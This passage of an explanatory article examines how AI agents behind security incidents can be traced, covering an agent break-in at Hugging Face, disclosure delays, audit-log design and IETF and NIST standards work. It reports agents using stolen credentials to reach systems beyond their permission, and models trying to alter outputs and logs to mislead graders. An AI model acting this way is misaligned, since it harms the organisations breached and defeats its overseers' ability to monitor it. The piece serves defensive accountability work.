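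OpenAI's report also describes an episode in May in which its agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

| Case | First access | Operator identified | Days to attribution | Disclosure | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 9 | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 and 10 |
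| Medicare portal | 18 June | — | — | 10 September, to the government | 84 |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Tests from April onwards | — | — | 30 July | Up to 120 |
| Hugging Face users' tokens | 13 May | — | — | By 26 August, in OpenAI's report | Up to 105 |

In the rows with dashes, the dates give only the total delay from break-in to report. A delay of 84 days could mean that the operator took 80 days to notice the break-in and four to report it, or that it noticed at once and waited 84 days to report it. Better tracing would help in the first case, and a duty to report would help in the second.

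In the Hugging Face case, ten days passed between the first access and OpenAI's announcement, eight of them before the alert of 19 July. Making the link took about one more day, and telling the public took about another. Most of the delay therefore came before OpenAI knew there was anything to trace, and tracing was quick once both companies compared their records.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June, its monitoring flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a particular cybersecurity test. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warnings. In June, at least, staff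 knew which test was responsible, so a better label would not have changed their decision.

### What a traceable record contains

Suppose the search agent from the Denver example starts a helper to look up fares, and the helper tries to open another passenger's booking on the airline's website. The airline could trace it with a log entry like this:

```
time:        3 March, 14:07:31
action:      open booking 5512 (refused)
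agent:       helper, run e88, search.example
started by:  search agent, run e04, search.example
hired by:    booking agent, run 7c1, travel.example
principal:   customer a91 of travel.example
permission:  search for fares, until Tuesday 18:00
report to:   security desk, search.example
previous:    hash 91d0
```

The airline reports run e88 to the search company's security desk. The search company stops that run and checks whether e04 told it to open the booking. If the trail leads further back, the travel company can look up run 7c1 and customer a91. The airline doesn't need to know the traveller's name. The permission line shows that the helper went beyond its task. The airline must check each company's signature on its part of the chain, because otherwise a dishonest helper could invent the two agents above it.

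The run numbers matter because thousands of copies would share the software's name. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's November meeting discussed this confusion in OAuth, where it is not always clear whether a client identifier refers to the software or to one running copy. At OpenAI, many research runs shared one credential for an internal server, so the credential did not identify which agent had made a request. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) suggests that an investigator might have to tell hundreds of runs apart.

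#### Keeping the record honest

The last line of the entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which makes later changes detectable. As with the public log for software packages, this reveals changes made by the operator only if someone outside the company keeps an earlier hash.

A product from the software company Traefik Labs works on this principle. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026), it sends fingerprints of a company's logs to a transparency log, where separately run witnesses can detect whether anyone has rewritten or shortened the history they saw. The logs stay with the company. The product also records refused actions, which would include the helper's attempt to open the booking. This description comes from the vendor's launch announcement, so it doesn't show how well the product works in practice.

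Witnesses can't detect a change made before they receive the fingerprint. If they receive one every hour, the operator can still rewrite up to an hour of events, and it can also leave an event out from the start. The risk that an agent will tamper with its own log is another reason to have software outside the agent's control write it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to mislead automated graders. None of the observed attempts to alter their tool records reached the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read.

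#### Someone to call, and a way to stop the agent

A contact is useful only if the person who answers can stop the agent. Anthropic's crawler sends a contact address with its requests, and Hugging Face published one for people with information about the break-in. Under OpenAI's new plan, its monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting serious misbehaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outside victim would need an equally direct way to reach those staff.

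A victim can replace stolen credentials before it knows who took them, as Hugging Face did with at least two, but the agents can then move on to others. Stopping the agents requires tracing them to their operator, and even the operator may struggle to find every copy. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work that used the family of internal models behind most of the attack, but they found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

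Many companies may be less prepared. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a Kiteworks survey in which 60% of organisations could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent. Kiteworks sells security products, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

### Agents that carry no label

This works for the helper because it presents its run number when it contacts the airline. An agent that logs in with a stolen password and identifies itself as Chrome presents no run number, so the airline's log shows what looks like a passenger opening her own booking. In guidance quoted by Zuplo, six national cyber agencies warn of a related case in which a hijacked agent acts under a trusted identity and "produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection".

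The agents in the Hugging Face case used other people's credentials, including 14 that one agent found in a public dataset. OpenAI could have required every agent to carry an ID on approved connections, but these agents were not supposed to reach Hugging Face. The closest thing to an ID in Hugging Face's evidence was the name of OpenAI's server, which apparently got there by accident.

Voluntary IDs therefore help mainly with operators who would answer a complaint anyway. OpenAI, for example, cooperated once it had made the connection, and a clear label in the first suspicious request could have saved up to a week. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a rented computer would leave the label out.

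#### Logs that operators keep

An operator's logs can identify an agent even when the victim's logs can't, as happened in July. A victim could speed this up by sending large AI companies hashes of the stolen credentials. Each company would hash the credentials in its agents' records and look for a match. Such credentials are usually long random strings, so the hashes would not reveal them.

The agents had posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on an internal OpenAI server on 11 July. Such a search of that server on the day of Hugging Face's disclosure might have found the match four days before the investigators did.

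Such searches would require companies to keep large amounts of sensitive data about what their agents do and protect it from thieves. The method also fails when an operator keeps no logs. An operator that finds a match may choose not to report it, especially if it expects a lawsuit.

#### A duty to report

The law could require operators to tell victims within, say, three days of linking an agent to a break-in. OpenAI would have met this deadline in July, since it told Hugging Face on the day it made the link. In the Medicare case, a three-day rule could have led the operator to give notice up to 81 days earlier if it knew immediately, but would have made no difference if it found out in September.

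Such a duty also gives a careless operator a reason not to investigate, because the reporting deadline is counted only from when it finds the link. Counting from the first suspicious alert would remove that incentive but produce many mistaken reports, and small companies would have to spend time on each one. A reasonable compromise would be a quick private warning to the likely victim, followed by a public report once the facts are clearer. The victim could then replace its credentials without waiting for the operator to finish investigating.

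#### Refusing agents without an ID

A website could refuse any agent that doesn't identify its operator. This would keep out some careless agents, but an agent posing as a person would still get in unless the site made people prove their identity too. That would burden every visitor with a rule aimed at agents and prevent anyone from reading a page anonymously.

The site could instead limit the rule to risky functions. Hugging Face, for example, could require a verified operator before its computers process a new dataset, while leaving downloads open to all. Hobbyists who share datasets under a nickname would find this a nuisance, and an attacker using a verified user's stolen login would still get through.

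Tokens tied to a private key would help more against that thief. Tying the exposed tokens to keys would have made them much less useful to OpenAI's agents, whether or not Hugging Face could identify the operator. But every program that logs in with a simple token would need changing, and tied tokens wouldn't stop an agent that gets in through a flaw in the site's software.

### The AUDIT session at the IETF

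Logs that track an agent across companies need a common format. Kühlewind (2026) argues in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting at the IETF, that existing logs and permission systems each capture only part of what happened. A company can't easily combine its records with another company's to find out who started an action, on whose authority, and how the permissions changed along the way.

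The proposal would add a shared format for audit records and a way to pass information about the chain with each request, for example in an extra header. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft of the design, also includes receipts from transparency logs. The aim is to reconstruct the whole path from what the user wanted to what the agents did. The airline in the example could use such a system, but it would have helped Hugging Face little in July, because it relies on the agents to pass on information about who is running them.

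The IETF turned down the first request on 6 July 2026, according to the history of Kühlewind's proposal. A session on AUDIT was held in November at the IETF's San Francisco meeting. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to start a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and gave the longest slot, 30 minutes, to an open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter. It also included time to discuss how logging differs from auditing, and to discuss privacy, since detailed logs can expose what people asked their agents to do. It is not yet clear whether the session will lead to a working group.

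NIST is still working out its requirements too. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said the NCCoE had received around 650 emailed responses to its concept paper, according to Biometric Update. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to start afresh. NIST is beginning with how to identify agents, tell them apart from people and establish who delegated authority to them.
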